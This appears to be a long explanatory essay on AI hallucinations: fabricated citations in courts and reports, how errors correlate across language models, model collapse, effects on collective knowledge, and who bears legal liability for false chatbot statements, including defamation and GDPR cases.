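The best-known American case is still *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Two lawyers in a lawsuit against an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Charlotin notes that the judge punished them more for standing by the error than for making it.

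Courts have continued to treat dishonesty as the aggravating factor. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for being dishonest about four hallucinated cases and for other violations, including neglecting clients (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)). Because the suspension covered more than the false citations, it doesn't show what penalty four invented citations alone would bring. English judges warned in 2025 that penalties could go as far as contempt of court and referral to the police.

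Whether fines deter people from filing false references depends on how likely the fines are. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs an hour to look up every citation, checking costs more than the expected fine when the chance of a $5,000 fine is below 6%. Lawyers also risk disciplinary proceedings and lost clients, which raise the stakes considerably, but these risks don't apply to people without lawyers, who account for most of the known British incidents. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 entries, of which 64% involve people without lawyers, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. These shares don't show which group makes more mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings each group produced with AI.

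The output of paid specialist tools also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those products have probably improved since.

### False citations without proof of AI

On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that don't exist. The defence lawyer admitted not checking enough and couldn't explain where the citations had come from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It didn't decide whether AI was involved, because lawyers must verify their citations either way.

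Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the company Axis Intelligence nonetheless included the case among 48 documented incidents in its public tracker of AI failures, and entered "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial, but the tracker's own rules exclude judgments that don't establish where a false citation came from.

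The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI was absent, any more than the false citations prove that it was present. How likely AI is depends on how often false citations arise in other ways. Zhao and colleagues deal with the same problem by assigning each unmatched reference a probability of being an AI invention. In the simple version of their method above,

P(AI invention | unmatched) = (u − u₀)/u

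With 0.9% of references unmatched, compared with 0.5% before chatbots, the probability that AI caused any given unmatched reference is 44%. Blaming AI for every one would be wrong more often than right, even though AI clearly caused the increase. The probability is likely to be higher for court cases, since a typing error rarely produces a full and plausible citation to a precedent that doesn't exist. But there is no baseline for courts, because nobody systematically counted false citations in filings before 2023.

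Lee is more careful than the Axis tracker and warns that inclusion in the British list doesn't establish that anyone used AI. That distinction matters to the person accused, but the court record needs the same correction whether the false case came from a chatbot, a colleague's notes or a dishonest lawyer.

### Reports by governments and consultancies

In May 2025, a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on the health of American children. The news site NOTUS looked up the report's several hundred references and said that seven of the cited works didn't exist. An epidemiologist named as the author of one of them told the site she hadn't written it. Some of the web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves behind, which suggests that ChatGPT had supplied them. The White House blamed "formatting issues". The government replaced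 the report with a corrected version and said the substance was unchanged.

Australia's employment department also received false references, in a review that it bought from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because the review credited a colleague with a book outside the colleague's field. The book didn't exist, and neither did several other sources or a quotation attributed to a federal court judgment. In October 2025, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed.

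In both cases the conclusions stayed the same after the references were changed. The conclusions may have rested on other evidence, such as Deloitte's own examination of the computer system, or the writers may have reached them first and added the references afterwards. Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had replaced some single invented references with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims hadn't come from any particular source. A reviewer would have to check whether the replacements support each claim that lost its reference, because a public statement that the substance is unaffected doesn't show this.

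### Who looks for the errors

Courts have an advantage over science and government because each side employs someone to find faults in the other's argument. The boy's lawyers discovered that the cited case did not exist within days of seeing the citation, although two prosecutors had approved the decision that relied on it. This check works badly when the opponent has no lawyer or doesn't see the document, as happened for the first five months of the boy's case. A judge can also strike out a false citation before it affects a ruling. An invented precedent enters case law only if a judge relies on it, and a higher court can then overrule the decision.

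Unlike a court filing, a scientific paper has no opponent to check its references. Reviewers are usually unpaid and concentrate on the argument, and a reader who can't find a cited paper will probably give up. Official reports may not even have reviewers, and outsiders found the invented references in both of the cases above. Governments and consultancies can replace a report on a website within days, but an invented reference in a journal stays in every copy and database that already contains it, even after the journal prints a correction.

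This evidence does not show that courts correct a larger share of their errors. Zhao and colleagues searched millions of papers for fabricated references that nobody had noticed, while Charlotin's list contains only fabrications that a court found. A fair comparison would require the same kind of search of a random sample of court filings and official reports. The scientific data also end in August 2025, before the fall in court cases began, so the number of fabricated references in papers may have peaked since.

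Science has the best tools for checking references automatically. A journal could search a database for every work cited in a submission and ask authors for a link to any it didn't find. Some of the flagged works would be real, as the 44% in the example above implies, but an author who has read an obscure paper can quickly supply a copy. Courts can also make the people who cite a source responsible for showing that it exists. UNC Law Library mentions a new court rule in one American state that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

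The second half of that rule is much harder to enforce, because software can establish that a case or paper exists, but somebody has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues think that real references attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented ones, and reliable methods for detecting them are still in development. The English prosecutor's correction shows the difficulty. Any database search would find *R v JTB*, but it took lawyers on both sides and two judges to resolve whether the case contained the propositions in the written reasons.

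## What happens when many people rely on the same models

The lawyers who discovered that *R v J* didn't exist had looked for the case themselves. Groups often catch mistakes this way, because their members get information from different places and seldom all make the same error. If everyone asks the same chatbot, the group may be right less often than before, even though each person is right more often.

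### Individual and group accuracy

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained why a group can be more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of them right. If each voter is right with a probability p above one half, and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of voters n grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For an odd n,

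P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether their town's budget is in deficit, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If they all copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each resident is much better informed, but they are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 90% of the time. The table shows some cases in between.

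| Residents who copy the chatbot | Average resident is right | Majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 51 | 75% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

A few copiers help the group, because they vote well and are too few to swing the result. With 20 copiers, if the chatbot is wrong, 51 of the other 81 residents must vote correctly for the group to get the right answer, which happens about a third of the time. With 51 or more copiers, the chatbot decides every vote.

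Copying the chatbot is still the better choice for anyone who acts alone, such as a visitor choosing a day for the museum. It is also better for the group if the chatbot is right more than 98% of the time, or if most residents share a misconception. If each resident were right only 40% of the time, then by the same theorem the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

Asking one model many times doesn't restore independence. In the earlier example, a model gave "Monday" a probability of 0.6 although the museum closes on Tuesdays. If 101 visitors ask it, each gets a separate random draw, but there is a 98% chance that most will read "Monday".

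### How often different models make the same mistake

People use several chatbots, so errors could still cancel out if the models made different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

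Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of additional models with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

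Human panels were worth four to six votes. That comparison favours people, because a mistake shared by most of the 100 people would count as the right answer.

Tests in law and forecasting also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

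Models agree less when they invent something than when they choose a tempting wrong option. When developers ask chatbots for software packages, the chatbots sometimes name packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compared these invented names across recent models and found that, on average, two models shared only 22% of all the names that either had invented. *HalluScore* (2026) found that many models hallucinate on the same hard questions, but that stronger ones such as GPT-5 have more distinct patterns, which fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' result for accurate models. Someone who compares two chatbots' answers therefore has a good chance of noticing an invented name or date, but is less likely to notice a common misconception.

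When every model gets a problem wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can be right. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models and found that all of them failed on 5.2%, about twice the share predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. But that figure rests on only 17 problems, and some may not be real errors, because a faulty answer key would make every good model appear to fail.

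These correlations also limit what a user gains by asking a second chatbot to check the first. Suppose the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 2.5%, which is five times as many but still half as many as the better model accepts alone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, such pairing lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When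 they read the verdicts another way, shared acceptance rose slightly.

### When answers become sources

A chatbot's errors can multiply if its answers end up in the texts that later answers draw on. A simple model shows how much depends on correction. A record, such as an online encyclopedia, grows by a fraction g each period. New text is false at a rate e, plus a share b of the record's existing false share f, because writers copy from the record. Editors correct a fraction r of the false items. The false share in the next period is

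f′ = [(1 − r)f + g(e + bf)]/(1 + g)

and it settles where f′ equals f, at

f = ge/(r + g(1 − b))

The values below are only an illustration, not estimates for any real record.

| Case | g | e | b | r | False share settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody corrects anything | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0 | 20% |
| Editors correct 5% of false items | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.3% |
| The same, but the record grows five times as fast | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10% |
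| Nobody corrects anything, but writers copy less | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 4% |

In the top row, writers introduce new errors at a rate of 2%, but copying raises the false share to 20%. Correcting 5% of the false items each period prevents most of this increase, because each correction also prevents the copies that the item would have produced. The growth rate affects the final false share only when errors are corrected. If AI lets people write five times as much while editors still correct 5% of the false items, the false share triples.

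The change would also be slow. Starting from 2%, the record in the top row would be 3.6% false after ten periods and would take 76 periods to reach 11%, halfway to 20%. If a period is a year, people would have decades to start correcting it. The values of b and r for the web are unknown, but the invented references that have entries in Google Scholar are a sign that b isn't zero in science.

### Models trained on the output of models

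Developers now train new models partly on web text that earlier models generated. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of repeating this over several generations in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting the real articles. The researchers called this model collapse and argued that rare content disappears first.

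Chance alone can cause rare facts to be lost when models are trained on other models' output. If a fact appears in one sentence in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, since (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 is about 0.37. A model trained on a sample without the fact can't learn it from that sample, and later models can't learn it from that model's output. For a fact that appears in one sentence in 1,000, the chance that a sample of the same size misses it is below one in 20,000.

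Shumailov and colleagues also reported that performance declined only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, although many people took their main result as a forecast that AI would ruin itself. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text is usually added to old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to the original stories. In a simplified mathematical version, n rounds of replacement multiply the first round's error by n, while accumulation multiplies it by at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

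Later work has not fully settled the matter. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes research arguing that accumulation only delays collapse and that models may need fresh human data in every round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a proof that even a model trained only on another model's output need not collapse if the other model draws on stable sources.

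The disagreement is partly about the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with images, the error doubled and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. A strict definition may also be why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. Schaeffer, who also worked on the 2024 reply, and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forecasts rest on unrealistic assumptions but that the loss of rare content is a real threat. Leading models now answer far more factual questions correctly than they did in 2025, which supports their conclusion about the catastrophic forecasts.

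Evidence is mixed on whether AI is narrowing the range of available knowledge. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, extracted 70 million claims from the answers of 27 models on 155 topics. The variety of claims mostly increased between the models of late 2022 and those of 2025, but every model offered less variety than the top results of a web search, and larger models offered less than smaller ones. This measure doesn't capture accuracy, so a model that invented a different falsehood each time would score well. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same training text among one, two, four or sixteen small models, which then trained on their pooled output. The single model did best at first, but over ten rounds the group of four did best.

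### Who keeps finding things out

Copied facts can also go out of date. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, assigned each of 2,000 invented people to a city and moved some of them between generations of a small model. In one test, 40% of the people moved each time and 30% of the training text was fresh. Models that built on their predecessors gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% for models that received only fresh text.

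Fresh text has to come from somebody, and Le analyses what happens if people ask a model instead of finding things out. Let a right answer be worth 1, and let finding it out yourself cost c, so that doing so yields 1 − c. Asking the model is free and yields its accuracy, a. People ask as long as a is above 1 − c, but the more they ask, the less fresh text they write, and the model's accuracy falls until

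a = 1 − c

If c is 0.3, the model ends up right 70% of the time, and people are no better off than without it. If 5% of facts change each generation, people who found things out for themselves must still supply 12% of the text. Le bases this analysis on Rogers' paradox, a result about imitation that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988.

The conclusion is weaker when research is harder for some people than for others, because those who find it hardest then gain from the model. Le also assumes that facts enter the record only through people who needed to know them, but a museum publishes its own opening hours because it wants visitors. The worry applies better to local reporting, which somebody has to fund. Easy checking also changes the outcome. If checking an answer reduces a user's benefit by 0.05, and users do their own research when the answer is wrong, the average benefit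 rises from 0.70 to 0.93. These results come from equations and simulated people, and Le has not tested them on real users. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) also stresses the value of judging when to learn from an AI, based on simulations that it describes as simplistic.

### Simulated populations

Other simulations are about opinions. In a standard model, each person's opinion is a number from −1 to 1, and people repeatedly move to the average of their own opinion and any of their friends' opinions that lie within a threshold distance of it. With a threshold of 0.5, a person at 0 whose friends are at 0.4 and −0.8 ignores the second friend and moves to 0.2.

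Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, added a language model with a fixed opinion to a simulation of people influencing each other's opinions. Some simulated people ignored the model, some listened to both it and their neighbours, and some listened only to it. Opinions were 38.6% more diverse when everyone relied on it partly than when nobody used it. When everyone relied on it fully, they all held its opinion, as the simulation's rules guaranteed. The increase in diversity is a less obvious result, but it also depends on the rules. Real chatbots, unlike the simulated model, don't give every user the same opinion.

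*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people and an AI learn from each other. In the model, a whole population can become confident in a false belief if people trust the AI too much. The researchers also examined real conversations with chatbots and found some loss of variety in the concepts people discussed after new model versions came out. They consider this partial support for the hypothesis, but a change in who was using the chatbots could have had the same effect.

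Some researchers use language models to simulate the people. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, cautions that this works only if the models reproduce human behaviour. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) lists excessive agreement as a common problem, so a simulated crowd may reach consensus only because the models agree too readily. Simulations can identify assumptions that are enough to produce lock-in or consensus, but estimating how likely either is requires measuring whom real people listen to and how much.

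### Is shared reality eroding?

Many people fear that AI is eroding shared reality, meaning the facts that people accept even when they disagree about what to do. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked AI experts and American voters about 18 risks, including a collapse of the information ecosystem. Overall, voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than experts did. These ratings measure concern and don't show how large the risks are.

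Fears about how AI models will affect people's beliefs partly conflict. If most people rely on a few similar models, they should come to share more beliefs, including some false ones. But if chatbots agree with whatever each user thinks, people's beliefs should drift apart. People might also see so much false material that they doubt everything.

General distrust can do harm even if nobody believes a falsehood. Suppose a genuine leaked email shows that a mayor took a bribe. If such an email is 20 times as likely to appear when a mayor is guilty as when a mayor is innocent, a reader who began with a 10% suspicion should raise it to 69%. If convincing forgeries become so common that such an email is only twice as likely to appear when a mayor is guilty, the same reader should raise it only to 18%. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage this gives guilty people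 the "liar's dividend". In experiments that Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published in 2024, politicians who dismissed true reports of a scandal as misinformation regained some support when the reports were in writing, but not when there was video. Politicians used this tactic before chatbots existed, and American trust in the news media had been falling for decades, so low trust today isn't in itself evidence of harm from AI.

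People and the media also share mistakes. For example, hundreds of newspapers may print the same error from an agency report. A population that relies on chatbots should therefore be compared with one that relies on a few agencies, broadcasters and search engines, which would itself fall well short of Condorcet's 98%. Chatbots make groups less accurate only if they replace sources that were more independent or more accurate. That risk probably varies by subject, and it is greater in a town with three competing newspapers than in a town with none.

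AI can also reduce the work of checking, which would raise r in the model of the record. Suppose a tool reads a million statements, of which 3% are false, and flags 80% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It flags 24,000 false statements and 48,500 true ones. Editors who review the flags have to read 72,500 statements instead of a million, and can correct most of the errors. But if a website automatically deleted everything the tool flagged, it would delete about two true statements for every false one. The researchers who used AI to search Wikipedia for contradictions avoided this problem by confirming the results by hand.

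Showing the tool's verdicts directly to readers may help less. In a 2024 experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT recognised most false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline false, they believed the headline less. Today's models make fewer such errors. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories also worked better, perhaps because the chatbot gave evidence as well as a verdict.

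AI fact-checkers need evidence from outside the published record. If one finds the same wrong closing day for a museum on ten websites, it may mark that day as correct, even if all ten sites copied it from one chatbot. A phone call to the museum would be better evidence than the ten websites.

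## Who answers for a false statement

If a museum's receptionist tells a caller the wrong closing day, the caller can complain, and the receptionist may have to explain the mistake. People trust one another's statements partly for this reason. Peirce compared asserting something to swearing an oath, because the speaker accepts the consequences if the statement is false. Some philosophers of testimony go further and think that telling someone a fact is offering them this kind of guarantee.

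A language model has no job, savings or friendships to lose, so it has nothing to back a guarantee with. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, point out that the law can hold only the people and organisations around a model accountable, not the model itself. The candidates are the developer that built the model, the deployer that offers it to customers, and the user who repeats what it wrote.

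### Developer, deployer or user

The developer has the most control over how often a model makes false statements. It chooses the training data and rewards and can measure error rates, while a user sees one answer at a time. But nobody at the company reads an answer before it appears. If developers had to pay for every false answer, a developer whose product gave a billion answers a week, with one error in 10,000, could face 100,000 compensation claims a week, even if nobody knew how to build a more accurate model.

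A deployer knows its own business, so an airline can test a chatbot on its refund rules and withdraw the chatbot if it fails. But a small museum that rents a chatbot can't inspect or retrain the model, and the developer may change it overnight. Google and OpenAI also run their own chatbots, so often there is no separate deployer.

The user is the last person who can check an answer and the only one who knows how it will be used. A museum's closing day, for example, needs more checking for a printed guidebook than for a family outing. Courts already hold lawyers responsible for checking when they fine them for filing invented cases. But a false statement can also do harm when no user repeats it. If a chatbot privately tells 10,000 people that an honest builder is a fraud, and each of them hires someone else, the builder loses work and may never learn why.

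More than one party can be responsible for a false statement. A guidebook publisher that prints a wrong closing day supplied by an AI owes its readers a correction, whether or not the AI's developer owes the publisher anything.

### Defamation and fault

Defamation is a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. In the United States, public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private plaintiffs usually need to prove only negligence. A law called Section 230 gives websites a defence when other people supply the content, but the law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't cover text an AI system generates.

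| Case | Alleged falsehood | Outcome or main ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist joined the attack on the US Capitol | The parties settled in August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general sued a solar company | A federal judge returned the case to state court in January 2026 |
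| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist committed sexual assault and other crimes | A Delaware judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | An author is serving a life sentence for murder | A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 |

Mark Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI was apparently the first over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely said that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) gives three reasons why the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. Second, Walters failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent, but the judge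 thought his argument would make the company liable for any error, however careful it had been, and as a public figure Walters had to prove actual malice anyway. Third, he had suffered no loss.

The ruling about the reasonable reader depended a lot on Riehl's circumstances. The judge wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate (quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025)). Riehl also had the real complaint and soon discovered the error. In the Keene case, Google made the much broader argument that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's *Google* (2026)).

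Google's argument is weak as a description of how people behave. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a warning did little to stop unsure students from following the chatbot. Companies also advertise their products as sources of information. Wachter and colleagues quote Microsoft's promise that its Bing chatbot was "like having a research assistant", alongside its notice telling users to double-check the facts. If a general disclaimer were always enough, a company could sell a product for answering questions and then defend each falsehood by saying that nobody should have believed it.

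Wolf River Electric has a better case than Walters had, because it appears to be a private plaintiff and claims specific losses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading on Google that the company was facing a lawsuit. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It will have to show how much of this damage the AI Overview caused.

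### Telling the company about the error

Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the sentence about Walters, but once a company receives a letter about a false accusation, it knows that its model produces them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggested that continuing to publish false statements after such a warning might be enough to show actual malice.

The activist Robby Starbuck relies on this argument against Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, then sent letters that reached the company's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements in his suit, all made by Google's AI after the letters, include claims that he had abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist and had shot a man in the leg. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) ruled that he might be able to prove actual malice. He must still show that the people responsible for the AI's output knew about the falsehoods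 and could have acted.

The ruling leaves open whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for the sake of argument that it can. It also leaves open whether disclaimers protect Google. Adams couldn't tell which users had seen what wording, and under Delaware law Starbuck doesn't have to prove that readers believed the statements.

Starbuck also cites the chatbot's own statements that it had given false information about him to exactly 2,843,917 users and that its designers had deliberately biased it against him. Google replied that he can't accuse the chatbot of fabrication and then rely on its output. Adams let the claims stand because, at this stage, Delaware requires only that an allegation be possible. The chatbot's statements are very weak evidence, since a model can produce a seven-digit number without access to usage records, just as DeepSeek produced three birthdays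 for Kalai. Google's logs would be far better evidence.

James Keene's case also depends on what Google did after being warned. Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that he complained three times in mid-2025 and that Google apologised privately. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that an AI Overview still described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on 27 September 2026. His first complaint concerned a different statement, about a life sentence for murder. Removing one sentence therefore isn't enough, because the model can generate another.

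A Munich court ruled more firmly in June 2026, ordering Google to remove false statements from its AI Overviews or pay a fine. People who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam" got an AI Overview that wrongly confirmed their suspicion because it had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. Google argued that the content wasn't its own. The court answered that an AI Overview makes "independent, new, and substantive statements" instead of listing links, and that only Google can correct them, as ASIS International reports.

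The court ruled against Google even though a disclaimer told users to verify the information. The ruling is preliminary (Belanger, 2026, *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says*), and Google is contesting it. The plaintiffs also had to prove less than they would in an American suit for damages, because German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding the company at fault. That remedy suits AI errors well, since the person harmed usually wants the statement removed and an honest mistake can't bankrupt the company.

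### When a company's own chatbot is wrong

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

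In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer, Moffatt, reasonable care, its chatbot's statement was untrue, and he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more accurate than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

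The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound and doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked. The reasoning applies when a business tells its own customer about its own terms. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT the same question, Air Canada would have had no part in the error, and he would have had to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care when describing another company's refund rules.

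### Invented facts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong. Someone who complains to a regulator doesn't have to prove malice or financial loss, or show that anyone else read the statement.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but couldn't correct the date alone. In March 2025, noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) recount in *Beyond Accuracy* that ChatGPT made up a story in which he had murdered his children. True details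 in the story, such as his home town, made it more believable.

A bank can correct a customer's record by changing one entry, but a language model has no such entry for the murders. It may produce the story in only some answers, which makes a correction hard to verify. If the story appears once in every 1,000 answers, a tester who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The tester would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

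Much therefore depends on what counts as a reasonable step. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's regulator treats the accuracy principle as a practical tool against hallucinations and points to retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. These measures reduce false statements about people in general but don't guarantee that a particular one won't recur. The GDPR also protects only people, so it gives Wolf River no remedy and doesn't apply to a false claim about a medicine or a battle.

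### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose to fill this gap with a duty on developers. Their argument has five premises.

1. Language models produce "careless speech". This is text that looks authoritative but contains errors, leaves out context, hides uncertainty, cites sources badly or gives only one side of a debate.
2. People tend to believe it, because it is fluent and confident and disclaimers are easy to miss.
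3. The harm accumulates. Small errors and one-sided accounts wear away shared knowledge, even when no single answer hurts anybody much.
4. Existing law mostly misses this harm. Defamation law needs a victim, and European duties to tell the truth mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state bodies.
5. Voluntary technical fixes are insufficient.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" concludes that the law should require developers of general-purpose models, and of commercial products built on them, to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes and draw on a representative range of sources. The paper suggests creating this duty by extending a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

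The second and fourth premises are well supported. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, one of the laws the paper discusses. The EU's new rules on defective products cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for false beliefs.

The third premise has the least evidence behind it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the harm is hard to measure, and research on whether AI narrows the range of available knowledge has given mixed results. Recent progress complicates the fifth premise, because wrong answers on AA-Omniscience became much rarer without any such duty. But the leading model became no better at declining to answer, where companies have less to gain from improvement. The University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation*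 (2024) quotes Wachter as saying that current incentives favour limiting liability and maximising profit over truthfulness.

### Objections to the duty

A duty to tell the truth gives some official the power to decide what is true, including about the government. The US Supreme Court distrusts such powers, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) it struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Defenders of the duty can reply that it would bind companies, not citizens, and that it could regulate the care a developer takes instead of what its model says. A regulator could require the developer to test its model, show sources and mark uncertainty without ruling on any particular answer. This version is much easier to defend, though it would no longer guarantee true answers.

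Disputed facts cause a different problem. A regulator that relied on established medicine in 1975 would have penalised the true claim that bacteria can cause stomach ulcers. Requiring a range of sources would have helped in that case, but it might also oblige a model to present discredited theories alongside good ones. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can justifiably disagree about whether an answer is careless speech. Such disagreement is reasonable for a philosophical concept, but a company needs to know when it is breaking the law.

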